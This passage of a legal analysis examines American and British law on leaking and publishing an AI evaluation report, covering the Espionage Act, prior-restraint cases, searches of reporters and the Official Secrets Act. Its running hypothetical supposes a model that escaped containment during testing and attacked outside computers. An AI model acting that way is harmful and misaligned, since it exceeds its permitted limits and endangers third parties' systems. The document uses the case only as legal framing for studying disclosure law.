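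Complaints about the Board continued after it regained its quorum. Liz Oyer, a former US pardon attorney, sued in September 2026 over her 2025 dismissal and called the Board "a dead end". Government Executive reported that she accused the Board of repeatedly failing to decide her claims. Her account is one side of a lawsuit and does not show how the Board treats whistleblowers in general. But delay alone could discourage a CAISI employee from disclosing safety information, because the employee might spend years without a salary before learning whether the disclosure was protected.

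Contractors' employees depend less on the Board than federal employees do, who normally cannot take a whistleblower claim straight to a federal district court. A contractor's employee has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, and can later sue in district court and ask for a jury.

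## American reporters who receive or publish secrets

The reporter in the example has no government job to lose and has signed no secrecy agreement. But section 793(e) of the Espionage Act (U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*) applies to anyone with "unauthorized possession" and has no exception for the press, so its wording covers a reporter with a leaked classified report. It also covers wilfully keeping the material, so a reporter could in theory commit an offence without publishing anything.

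Two other subsections could also apply. Section 793(c) covers a person who receives a document connected with the national defense and has reason to believe both that someone obtained it illegally and that it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Section 793(g) covers a person who conspires with a source to break the other provisions.

The Supreme Court has never settled whether Congress meant section 793 to cover publishers. The word "publish" does not appear in the section, although it does appear in a nearby provision on wartime secrets. Justice William Douglas argued in 1971 that Congress had deliberately left publishing out of section 793(e). Justice Byron White replied in the same case that newspapers could plainly be prosecuted under it, since it covers anyone who "communicates" the material.

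In practice, prosecutors have overwhelmingly charged sources. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker lists four cases related to Brinksman's, from 2018 to 2026, all against people accused of leaking. The government has never won a trial against a reporter or news organisation under the Act for publishing secrets.

### Orders that forbid publication

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing articles based on the Pentagon Papers, a study copied by Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on it. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *Times*, and then the *Washington Post*, from printing more. Lawyers call such an order a prior restraint, because it prevents speech instead of punishing it afterwards. In *New York Times v. United States* the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the government had not justified a prior restraint.

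The Court's unsigned opinion was very short, and all nine Justices wrote separately, so the case did not produce one agreed test. Justice William Brennan's opinion required proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause a harm comparable to endangering a troopship at sea. Justice Potter Stewart's standard was direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country or its people.

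The Supreme Court's 1971 Pentagon Papers ruling decided only whether a court could stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing in advance, though people often treat it as permission to publish secrets. Justice Byron White voted with the newspapers, but he wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding Espionage Act convictions on facts that did not justify a prior restraint. The government never tested his view by prosecuting either newspaper.

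Eight years later the government did obtain an order, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, the "born secret" category in the Atomic Energy Act.

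Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article would let an amateur build a bomb, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one sooner. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage free speech, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war, so he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full trial.

Warren gave three reasons for treating the case differently from the Pentagon Papers. Those papers covered events three to twenty years in the past. The government had not explained convincingly in 1971 how publishing them would harm national security. And the Atomic Energy Act expressly lets the government ask a court to stop disclosures of Restricted Data, while no statute had authorised an order against the *Times*.

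His decision carries little weight as precedent because no appeals court ruled on the injunction. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, containing much of the same information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published Morland's article. The lawsuit is still the closest American case on publishing technical instructions that could help someone cause mass harm.

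### Punishment after publication

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) gives publishers their best argument against punishment. In 1993 an unknown person recorded a mobile-phone call between two negotiators for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The head of a local taxpayers' group received the recording and gave it to Fredrick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it although federal law prohibited disclosing illegally intercepted calls.

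The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, because Vopper had played no part in the interception and had obtained the recording lawfully, and because the subject was a matter of public concern. A reporter who receives an unsolicited leak about a dangerous failure can make the same three points.

It is harder to argue that a reporter lawfully obtained a classified document. The wiretap law did not make it a crime to receive the recording, but section 793 arguably makes it a crime to receive or keep the document, so a prosecutor could say the reporter never obtained it lawfully. Two of the six Justices in the majority, Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, also wrote a narrower opinion that relied on the threat to people's safety. The Court did not decide whether the same protection extends to trade secrets.

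Courts could have answered some of these questions in the case of Julian Assange. WikiLeaks, the website he founded, published hundreds of thousands of American military and diplomatic documents that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had leaked. In 2019 a grand jury charged Assange with 17 counts under the Espionage Act and one count of conspiring to break into a computer. Three of the Espionage Act counts were solely for publishing files that named people who had helped the United States.

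Assange fought extradition from Britain for five years. In June 2024, in a federal court in the Northern Mariana Islands, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defense information. The judge sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he flew home to Australia.

A guilty plea sets no precedent because the defendant stops contesting the charge. The judge checks that the plea is voluntary and has a factual basis, but does not have to decide whether a conviction after trial would have been constitutional. Assange told the court that he had believed the First Amendment protected his work, but accepted that he would have had difficulty winning. His case shows that prosecutors have been willing to charge someone for publishing, but a later defendant can still argue that such a charge is unconstitutional.

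### The Justice Department's rules on reporters' records

A reporter is much more likely to face a demand for records than a criminal charge. During the Biden administration, the Justice Department's rules on such demands (28 C.F.R. 50.10) broadly barred prosecutors from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants against journalists in leak investigations. Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded that policy in April 2025.

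The replacement took effect on 1 May 2025 and permits search warrants over leaks of classified and unclassified information, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (24 February 2026). Bondi justified the change by citing a leak of intelligence assessments about a Venezuelan gang and a leak that the Pentagon had placed a senior official on leave. The second leak concerned a personnel matter, which suggests that the department does not reserve these powers for the most serious secrets.

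The Justice Department's rules still describe subpoenas and warrants against the press as "extraordinary measures", and the attorney general must approve any search warrant. Prosecutors must draft the warrant narrowly and should use methods such as keyword searches to avoid unrelated reporting material. But the department can rewrite these rules, as it did in 2025, and reporters cannot enforce them in court.

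The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 gives reporters firmer protection. It generally forbids officials to search for or seize material that someone holds in order to publish it. Officials are supposed to use a subpoena instead, which the recipient can challenge before handing anything over. Congress passed the Act after the Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978).

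The Act has an exception for reporters who are suspects. The exception normally does not apply if the suspected offence is only receiving or possessing the material, since otherwise any leaked document would justify a search. But Congress let officials use the exception for offences involving national defense or classified information, so reporters have less protection from searches when the leaked document is classified.

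### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the federal workforce, for evidence against Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a contractor accused of copying classified reports for a reporter. They took two laptops, a phone, a portable drive, a recording device and an exercise watch.

A grand jury charged him eight days later with five counts of passing on secrets and one of keeping them. Cole, Polantz and Voytek (2026), in *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*, reported that neither Natanson nor the *Post* faced charges. According to the indictment, he sent photographs of classified documents and then told her he was "going quiet for a bit".

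William Porter, the magistrate judge who later ordered Brinksman's release, issued the warrant. He rejected the first two drafts, partly because the government seemed to be collecting information about Natanson's other sources. He approved a version limited to records received from or relating to Perez-Lugones since 1 October 2025. None of the government's lawyers mentioned the Privacy Protection Act, and Porter acknowledged he had not known about it. He wrote in February that he might well have refused the warrant if they had told him.

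The prosecutor who sought the warrant said he had believed the exception for suspects applied. Porter found this inadequate because, if receiving classified information automatically made a reporter a suspect, the Act would protect nobody in such a case. He warned prosecutors against labelling a reporter a suspect as a pretext for gathering evidence against someone else. He also wrote that courts had not resolved whether the Espionage Act can apply to a journalist who receives and publishes classified information.

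The government wanted a filter team of officials separate from the prosecutors to search the devices and pass on whatever the warrant covered. Porter compared this to "leaving the government's fox in charge of the Washington Post's henhouse". He decided to review the files himself, return everything unrelated to the warrant and let the government keep the rest. He refused to return the devices outright because they might contain top-secret material.

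In the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Judge rejects DOJ request to search Washington Post reporter’s electronic devices*, Gabe Rottman welcomed the decision and said the government's silence about the 1980 Act could continue to affect the case.

Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld Porter's plan in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 4 May. Under the test he applied, a court considers whether the information is relevant, whether the government can get it another way, and whether the government has a compelling interest in it. There might be only a handful of relevant documents among more than a thousand others, and the government had no compelling interest in reading the others if a judge could find the relevant ones.

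Trenga also held that the Privacy Protection Act barred the government from searching the protected material mixed in with the evidence. He wrote that the seizure "would appear" to be a prior restraint because it affected Natanson's ability to publish. Neither judge decided whether she had broken the law by receiving the documents.

Natanson was not charged, but the search badly disrupted her work. She told the court that her sources had gone silent and that she could not gather information or publish stories. She had almost 1,200 confidential sources, most of whom contacted her through the encrypted app Signal. The government suggested that she buy a new phone and laptop and open new accounts.

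In April, the government still had all the devices and could not unlock the phone, according to The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ presses for its own search of Post reporter’s phone, laptops*. Porter had not yet begun his review when Trenga ruled, almost four months after the search.

### The case for leak investigations

Bondi said the search was meant to catch someone responsible for illegal leaks that "pose a grave risk" to national security, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks DOJ from searching Washington Post reporter's phone and laptop*. Both judges accepted that protecting national security is a compelling interest. If investigators can never identify a source, the laws on classified information are very hard to enforce, and the leaked documents may stay on a reporter's laptop, where a foreign intelligence service could steal them.

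Prosecutors also had a practical reason to prefer a search to a subpoena. Perez-Lugones and Natanson had set their messages to delete themselves after one day, and a subpoena would have given notice before anyone secured the devices. This reason does not justify reading the rest of Natanson's files, because copying the devices would have preserved the messages no matter who reviewed them later.

Stein reported in *Government appeals order that court will search Post reporter’s devices* that prosecutors argued in the department's appeal that a reporter is subject to a lawful warrant "like any other citizen". They also said that only the executive branch has the expertise to recognise classified information. For example, if Natanson had emailed her editor a few secret details from an unnamed source, a judge might return the email without realising that it was classified. Trenga replied that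 the government could give the court confidential search terms.

Reporters have lost some of these disputes. In *United States v. Sterling* (2013), the Fourth Circuit held that *New York Times* reporter James Risen could not refuse to testify about his source in a criminal trial, though prosecutors eventually decided not to call him. Judith Miller, also of the *Times*, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to identify a source to a grand jury.

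On 10 November 2026 the Fourth Circuit ruled on the government's demand for journalists' LinkedIn records in its investigation of an article about a top-secret military operation abroad. A lower court had ordered LinkedIn to hand over 18 months of records showing whom the journalists had contacted. They had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5% appeared related to the leak, according to TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists' LinkedIn Records*.

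The appeals court told the lower court to narrow the order but refused to cancel it. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote that the government could not "scoop up reporters' records wholesale" to identify their sources, but that it deserved considerable latitude in a leak investigation, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court limits order for LinkedIn to disclose journalists' communications*.

A second order had barred LinkedIn from telling the journalists or their employer about the demand. The appeals court said LinkedIn should be able to tell one lawyer vetted by the government, unless prosecutors could justify the full ban. Reporters may therefore not know that investigators have asked for their records, and may depend on a technology company to object.

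### Aída Chávez

Chávez, the journalist in the Brinksman case, has not been charged, according to the Israeli news site ynet. The FBI's affidavit calls her only "Individual 1", but news organisations identified her from the details. The affidavit cites a fundraising post in which the journalist said she had published reporting based on classified assessments. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker found the same statement in a post by Chávez dated 28 September 2026.

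The post could help prosecutors in a case against Brinksman because it supports the claim that the articles drew on classified reports. If they charged Chávez, they could also cite it as evidence that she knew the material was secret. But the post did not name a source, and according to ynet two of her articles credited more than one official or source, so other people may have given her the same information.

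Prosecutors would have more trouble using section 793(c) if Chávez had only listened to Brinksman over the phone, because it lists documents, notes and similar objects but not spoken information. Section 793(e) covers spoken information, but prosecutors would then have to prove the "reason to believe" element against her.

The affidavit also describes Brinksman suggesting an edit to one of her drafts. Investigators found no classified information in the published article, and ordinary editing is not a crime. Evidence that she had asked him to open particular reports would be more serious and would weaken any comparison with Vopper, who played no part in making the recording.

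Investigators identified Brinksman apparently without seizing a journalist's devices, which weakens the argument that they need a reporter's files to find a source. But their evidence that he passed on secrets was circumstantial, so prosecutors might still want the journalist's messages to prove it.

### The reporter and the example report

For the reporter with the example report, the risks of conviction and of a search depend on different facts. The table covers a case in which the reporter did not help the source obtain the report and nobody has fixed the software flaw.

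| Material published | Order to stop publication | Conviction | Search or subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A, classified | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but the law is unsettled | A real risk |
| Part B, classified | Possible | More likely than for Part A, but still without a clear precedent | A real risk |
| Part A, unclassified | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Subpoena possible; the 1980 Act bars most searches |
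| Part B, unclassified | The developer might ask for one | Unlikely | Subpoena possible; the 1980 Act bars most searches |

Even if Part A is classified, the government would struggle to show that one page about a containment failure would cause immediate and irreparable damage. The reporter could also rely on *Bartnicki*, because the page concerns a danger to other people's computers. The government could prosecute the reporter under section 793(e), but it would have to defend a constitutional position that it has never had to win at trial.

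Classified Part B is closer to the *Progressive* case than to the Pentagon Papers. An attacker could use the steps on the day they appeared, so the harm would be far more immediate. Judges may still hesitate to block publication, because no statute authorises orders against publishing software flaws as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear secrets. The government would need to show which systems were exposed and why repairs would come too late to prevent the harm. If the test had involved nuclear weapons design, the government could use the Atomic Energy Act.

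A reporter who wanted to avoid helping attackers might send Part B privately to the software's maker, which would be much safer for the public than printing it. But section 793(e) also applies to this private warning if the page is national defense information and the engineers are not entitled to receive it. A prosecution for the warning seems very unlikely.

If neither part is classified, the Espionage Act is much less of a threat, and a legal challenge is more likely to come from the developer than from the government. The developer could sue over trade secrets in Part B, such as the design of its test system. Courts have been reluctant to block publication in such cases. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website operator from publishing Ford's confidential documents, even though he had probably violated a trade secrets law. A court could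 still award damages after publication.

An unclassified report could still lead to a subpoena, because the 2025 rules cover leaks of unclassified information. An official who disclosed the developer's secrets may have broken the Trade Secrets Act, which would give prosecutors a crime to investigate.

Leaving out Part B would reduce the reporter's risk of conviction but do much less to prevent a search or subpoena. Investigators looking for the leaker would want the same messages and call records whichever part the reporter had published.

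## Britain's Official Secrets Act and the AI Security Institute

Under Britain's *Official Secrets Act 1989*, whether leaking an evaluation is a crime depends on what the information is about, who disclosed it and, in most cases, the harm the disclosure caused or was likely to cause. Classification is neither necessary nor sufficient to make the leak a crime.

Parliament passed the Official Secrets Act 1989 to replace section 2 of the 1911 Act, which had covered almost anything an official learned at work. In 1985 a jury had acquitted Clive Ponting, a Ministry of Defence official charged under section 2, even though the judge's directions left him almost no defence. He had sent an MP documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The 1989 Act covers fewer subjects but has no public-interest defence.

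### Which people at AISI the Act covers

The Act's main offences apply to Crown servants and government contractors. Crown servants include anyone "employed in the civil service of the Crown", and AISI's staff fit that description. AISI has always been part of a government department. A recruitment notice from AISI (2024) described it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July 2026 that responsibility for it would move to the Cabinet Office.

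AISI's hiring also follows civil service rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the commission, which oversees civil service appointments, helped AISI recruit specialists quickly. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology advertised the job of AISI director with a civil service pension.

A government contractor is anyone who provides goods or services for a minister or the civil service, or who works for a firm that does. An engineer at a private firm that AISI pays to test models is therefore covered. A developer that lends AISI a model for free is less clearly a contractor, but its employees can still commit an offence if they disclose a report that AISI gave them in confidence.

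Stricter rules apply to members of the intelligence agencies and to people whom a minister has "notified" in writing that their work is connected with the agencies and that national security requires these rules. A notification lasts five years, and the minister can renew it. Notified people commit an offence by disclosing any information about security or intelligence that they got through that work, even if the disclosure does no harm.

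No public document shows that ministers have notified AISI's staff that the stricter rules apply to them. Some AISI jobs require security vetting, according to its careers page, but vetting is a background check and does not trigger those rules. "Signing the Official Secrets Act" does not trigger them either, and only reminds people of duties they already have.

A few people at AISI may fall under the stricter rules. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Someone on loan from GCHQ might still be a member of that agency while working at AISI. The rest of this section assumes that the official in the example is an ordinary civil servant who has not been notified.

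### The four categories of protected information

For ordinary civil servants, the Act protects only information that falls into one of its categories. The table applies these categories to the example report, assuming that AISI ran the test and nobody has fixed the software flaw.

| Category | Harm that makes disclosure an offence | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and intelligence (section 1) | Damage to the work of the intelligence agencies | Unlikely to qualify | Possible if an agency helped with the test or uses the flaw |
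| Defence (section 2) | Damage to the armed forces, or danger to British interests or citizens abroad | Only if the test concerned military matters | Only if the test concerned military matters |
| International relations (section 3) | Danger to British interests or citizens abroad, or serious obstruction of those interests | Possible if another government supplied the information in confidence | Possible if another government supplied the information in confidence |
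| Crime (section 4) | A crime, an escape from custody, or obstruction of the police | Unlikely to qualify | Probably qualifies |

In every category, prosecutors can rely on harm that was likely, even if it has not happened. Under section 1, a disclosure also counts as damaging if the document belongs to a class whose release would be likely to damage the agencies' work. Prosecutors could use this to avoid arguing in court about exactly what the document revealed.

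Under the Act, "security or intelligence" includes work that supports the intelligence agencies. AISI shares findings with national security partners, so some of its reports might qualify. Prosecutors would still have to show damage to the agencies, not just to AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, and that it could lose this access after a leak. The Act does not list that loss as a harm, so prosecutors would have to argue that it damaged the intelligence agencies or Britain's interests abroad.

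The defence category covers the armed forces' weapons, research relating to those weapons, and military planning. An ordinary test of a commercial model would fall outside it, but the category would probably apply if the testers had assessed the model as part of a weapon.

Section 3 matters more to AISI because AISI works closely with CAISI. The two institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Section 3 covers confidential information obtained from another state, including any organ of its government, so it covers information from CAISI. The information's confidentiality "may be sufficient" to show that disclosing it would be likely to cause harm. If CAISI supplied Part A in confidence, a British official could commit an offence by leaking it, even if it was unclassified in the United States. Section 3 does not protect secrets that come directly from OpenAI or Anthropic,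 because a developer is not a state.

### Part B and information useful for crime

Section 4 covers information whose disclosure results in a crime or is likely to. If the official published Part B before the flaw was fixed, someone could use it to break into a computer, which is an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The official would struggle to argue that they could not have foreseen this.

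Section 4 is unlikely to cover Part A, because it would not help an attacker much. Section 4 thus distinguishes information by how much it would help an attacker, which is close to what critics of American secrecy have proposed, though Parliament wrote the section long before anyone tested AI models.

Section 4 applies to information "such that its unauthorised disclosure would be likely to" lead to a crime. Read literally, this describes the document rather than the particular disclosure. An official who privately sent Part B to the software's maker without permission, to get the flaw repaired, might therefore commit an offence even though the message made a crime less likely. The official's lawyers could argue that the court should consider what this particular disclosure was likely to cause. Asking AISI to send the warning would be much safer for the official.

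Section 4 also protects information from intercepted communications and certain other intelligence operations. The source alone qualifies this information for protection, so prosecutors do not have to show that disclosing it would lead to a crime.

### Authorised disclosures and defences

Under section 7, a Crown servant has lawful authority to disclose information only when doing so is "in accordance with his official duty". A tester who reports a containment failure to a manager at AISI normally meets that test. A contractor has lawful authority only if the disclosure is officially authorised, or if it is part of the contracted work and breaks no official restriction.

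Ministers can also authorise publication. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks from AI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. His office published the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 30 November, the day after it was dated. AISI has also published an account of an incident from July 2026. An AISI employee who had released the same material without permission would have needed to argue that it fell outside the four categories or did no harm.

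Backbench MPs are not Crown servants, and the Act does not make disclosures to them lawful. In the United States, by contrast, an intelligence employee can take some secrets to a congressional committee by following a set procedure. A British MP could reveal Part A in the House of Commons without risking prosecution, because the Bill of Rights 1689 protects what members say in Parliament, but this would not protect the official who supplied it.

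The Act provides two main defences, both of which depend on what the defendant knew or believed:

- The defendant did not know, and had no reasonable cause to believe, that the information fell into the relevant category or that disclosing it would cause the relevant harm.
- The defendant believed that they had lawful authority to make the disclosure and had no reasonable cause to believe otherwise.

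The Act requires the defendant to "prove" these defences, but in *R v Keogh* (2007), a case about the defence and international relations categories, the Court of Appeal held that a defendant using the first one only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. Prosecutors must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. The official in the example could rely on this ruling if prosecutors claimed that Part A had endangered British interests abroad.

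The maximum sentence is two years in prison for each offence, compared with ten under the Espionage Act provision that prosecutors used against Brinksman. In England and Wales, most prosecutions need the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser. If the case concerns information likely to lead to a crime, the Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the prosecution service, must consent instead.

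### Shayler and Gun

David Shayler, a former officer in the security service MI5, gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday* in 1997 and alleged serious failures and wrongdoing by the intelligence agencies. Prosecutors charged him under sections 1 and 4 of the Official Secrets Act. He argued that he had acted in the public interest and that punishing him would violate his right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

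The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected both arguments in *R v Shayler* (2002). Lord Bingham found no public-interest defence in either section and considered the restrictions compatible with the Convention because they were not absolute. Shayler could have taken his concerns to a counsellor for agency staff, the police, the Attorney General or ministers, among others. He could also have asked for permission to publish, and a court could have reviewed a refusal. A jury later convicted him, and he received a six-month sentence.

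The ruling depends on those alternatives working. If every recipient ignored a report about a dangerous model, an official could argue that a prosecution would be disproportionate. But the Lords did not create an exception for officials who try the proper channels and fail. Section 7 is also oddly stricter for a serving AISI official than it was for Shayler, who had left MI5. The Act lets a former Crown servant take information to any Crown servant whose job is to deal with it, while a serving official has to show that the disclosure was part of their duty.

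Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the invasion of Iraq. The *Observer* published it in March 2003, and she admitted being the source. Prosecutors charged her under section 1, which did not require them to prove any damage.

Katharine Gun's lawyers planned to argue necessity, a common-law defence for people who break the law to prevent death or serious injury. They also asked for the Attorney General's advice on the legality of the war. In February 2004 prosecutors dropped the case, saying they could not disprove the necessity defence on its particular facts. Critics suspected the government wanted to keep the legal advice secret, but the Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, denied this.

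No court ruled on Gun's defence, so her case is not a precedent. In *Shayler*, the Lords had also avoided deciding whether necessity could excuse a leak. In the example report, the model attacked outside machines, but nothing suggests that anyone was about to die. A necessity argument would be stronger if the model had disrupted a hospital and the official could not reach anyone able to stop it.

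### Reporters and other recipients

Under section 5, people who receive protected information from a leak or in confidence can commit an offence by disclosing it without authority, but not by receiving it. Prosecutors must show that the recipient knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that the information was protected and had reached them in one of these ways.

If the information concerns security, defence or international relations, prosecutors must also prove that the reporter's disclosure was damaging and that the reporter knew, or had reasonable cause to believe, that it would be. A reporter who published Part A would have a good argument against such a charge, because a one-page account of a containment failure would probably not damage an intelligence agency or endanger British interests abroad.

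This extra damage test does not apply to the crime category. For section 4 to cover Part B, prosecutors must show that the information was likely to lead to a crime, but they do not have to prove separately that a reporter's particular article was damaging. A carefully edited article might therefore not be completely safe if it repeated protected details.

Section 7 gives reporters a lawful way to warn someone. It allows a person who is neither a Crown servant nor a government contractor to disclose protected information to a Crown servant for the purposes of that servant's job. A reporter or the developer's employee could therefore give Part B to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that handles computer security, and ask it to contact the software's maker. The Act offers them much less protection if they contact the maker directly, since its engineers are not Crown servants.

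A source's location and nationality also matter. Suppose AISI sends the report in confidence to a developer in California, and an American employee there leaks it to a London newspaper. The employee commits no offence under the 1989 Act, which covers conduct abroad only by British citizens and Crown servants. The newspaper would not commit the usual section 5 offence either, because that offence does not cover a leak of this kind by a foreigner abroad. The result would change if the employee were a British citizen or leaked the report in Britain.

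A different rule, section 6, applies if AISI shares a report on security, defence or international relations with another government and it leaks from there. Publishing the leaked report in Britain is an offence if doing so is damaging and the publisher knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that it would be. The offence does not apply if the other government has already made the information public.

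A reporter who refuses an official's formal demand to return Part B can also be jailed for up to three months. If the reporter does return it, the copy might help investigators identify the source.

### Keogh, O'Connor and the Belfast journalists

David Keogh, a communications officer at the Cabinet Office, leaked a record of an April 2004 meeting about Iraq between Tony Blair and George W. Bush. He gave it to Leo O'Connor, a researcher for the Labour MP Anthony Clarke. O'Connor put the document among Clarke's papers, and Clarke returned it to Downing Street.

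A jury convicted both men in May 2007. Keogh received a six-month sentence, and O'Connor, whom prosecutors had charged under section 5, received three months. O'Connor had passed the document to an MP, who returned it to the government. O'Connor had not published or sold it. His conviction suggests that someone who gave a classified evaluation to an MP could also be prosecuted.

The case of Trevor Birney and Barry McCaffrey shows how the Act can affect journalists who are never charged. They worked on *No Stone Unturned*, a 2017 documentary about the 1994 murder of six Catholic men in a bar in Loughinisland, Northern Ireland. The film named suspects and drew on a leaked document from the Police Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the police. In August 2018 police arrested both men on suspicion of breaking the Official Secrets Act and other offences, and searched their homes and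 office.

The High Court in Belfast quashed the search warrants in 2019. It found no overriding public interest that justified interfering with the protection of the journalists' sources. The police dropped the investigation and later agreed to pay £875,000 in damages to the two men and their film company.

The journalists also complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert surveillance. In December 2024 the tribunal ruled that the head of the Northern Irish police had unlawfully approved surveillance intended to identify their source. It also found that the police in Northern Ireland and London had unlawfully obtained phone data in earlier investigations, and it awarded each man £4,000. The rulings give British reporters better grounds for challenging a search or surveillance, but they came years after the investigators had acted and do not protect an official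 whom the police identify lawfully.

### The National Security Act 2023

The *National Security Act 2023* replaced the old spying offences with new ones that carry much longer sentences. Section 1 makes it an offence to obtain, copy, keep or disclose protected information, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Prosecutors have to prove three things:

- Someone had restricted access to the information to protect the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, or it would be reasonable to expect such a restriction.
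- The defendant acted for a purpose that they knew was "prejudicial to the safety or interests" of the country, or ought to have known was prejudicial given what else they knew.
- The conduct met the foreign power condition.

Information can be restricted "in any way", so an unclassified AISI report could qualify if AISI limited access for national security reasons. A restriction that served only to protect a developer's profits would probably not be enough. The second element does not require an intention to harm Britain. 25 Bedford Row, a barristers' chambers, notes that Parliament left "safety or interests" undefined. The chambers expects courts to follow an earlier case, *Chandler*, and let the government determine the state's interests.

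The foreign power condition is the main reason section 1 does not cover ordinary leaks. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a person meets the condition if they act for or on behalf of a foreign power and know this, or ought to. They also meet it if they intend to benefit a foreign power, even one that did not ask for help. An official who gives Part A to a British newspaper to inform the public does not meet the condition merely because foreign intelligence officers can read the article.

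The Act does not distinguish between friendly and hostile governments. If an AISI official sent Part B to CAISI without permission so that the Americans could protect their systems, the condition could be met, because the official would intend to benefit a foreign power. Prosecutors would still struggle to show a purpose prejudicial to Britain.

Prosecutors might find the trade secrets offence in section 2 of the 2023 Act easier to prove, because it does not require a prejudicial purpose. It applies when someone discloses a trade secret without authorisation, the disclosure meets the foreign power condition, and the person knew or ought to have known that it was unauthorised. If Part B revealed how the developer builds its test systems, the official could in theory face up to 14 years in prison for sending it to CAISI. A prosecution for warning an ally seems very unlikely, but an official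 would be wise to get the developer's consent first.

The National Security (State Threats) Act 2026 added to these laws. According to Baker McKenzie, it lets the Home Secretary designate bodies involved in threats from foreign powers, and makes it an offence to support them or obtain a material benefit from them. News organisations worried because a "material benefit" can include information. Wiggin's *National Security Act* reports that the government has promised to protect legitimate journalism. The Act would matter to a reporter who got an evaluation from a designated foreign group, but a leak directly from an AISI official would not involve such a group.

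### Where whistleblower protection stops

The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects British workers, including most civil servants, from dismissal and other retaliation for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. But section 43B(3) excludes any disclosure that is a crime. An official whose disclosure breaks the Official Secrets Act therefore loses this protection, even if the disclosure was useful.

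A whistleblower whose disclosure breaches the Official Secrets Act cannot rely on the public interest under either law. The Act has no public-interest defence, so a tribunal cannot find a leak lawful because it benefited the public. The employment law can protect disclosures made in the public interest, but only if making them is not a crime. It also excludes employees of MI5, MI6 (the foreign intelligence service) and GCHQ, so a GCHQ tester would have less protection than an AISI colleague who worked on the same evaluation.

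AISI staff keep their protection if they report through the right channel. An official who gives both parts of the example report to a manager acts within their official duty and commits no offence. AISI therefore could not lawfully punish them for raising a concern that the employment law covers.

Going to a reporter is harder. Even if Part A falls outside the Official Secrets Act, the official must reasonably believe that it shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The list includes breaches of legal duties and danger to someone's health or safety, but no general category for dangerous technology. A model's attack on outside computers might have put someone's health at risk, or the failed containment might have breached a duty to protect data. The official usually also needs a good reason for going outside the organisation, such as having reported the problem internally. Choosing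 a reporter must also be reasonable in the circumstances.

An official can sometimes satisfy these conditions. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant, lost her security clearance and then her job after giving the BBC information about the government's handling of the 2021 evacuation from Afghanistan. In February 2025 an employment tribunal ruled that her disclosure was protected and her dismissal unfair. Other tribunals do not have to follow the decision. It would help an AISI official who leaked Part A after managers had ignored a warning, but not one who leaked Part B if section 4 made that disclosure a crime.

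A developer could sue an official, an employee or a newspaper for breach of confidence if they disclosed its confidential information. English courts recognise a public-interest defence to that claim, but not to a charge under the Official Secrets Act. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees of a company that made breath-testing machines gave a newspaper internal documents that raised doubts about the machines' accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to use them because inaccurate readings could lead to wrongful convictions. A newspaper could make a similar argument about a flawed AI safety test.

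### The Law Commission's proposals

In its September 2020 report on the protection of official data, the Law Commission, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, proposed a public-interest defence for anyone charged with an unauthorised disclosure under the 1989 Act, including journalists. The defendant would have to prove that it was in the public interest both for the recipient to know the information and for it to be disclosed in that manner.

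The second condition would matter for Part B. An official could make a strong case for having sent the technical details privately to the engineers responsible for the software, but a much weaker one for having posted the same page online before the software was fixed.

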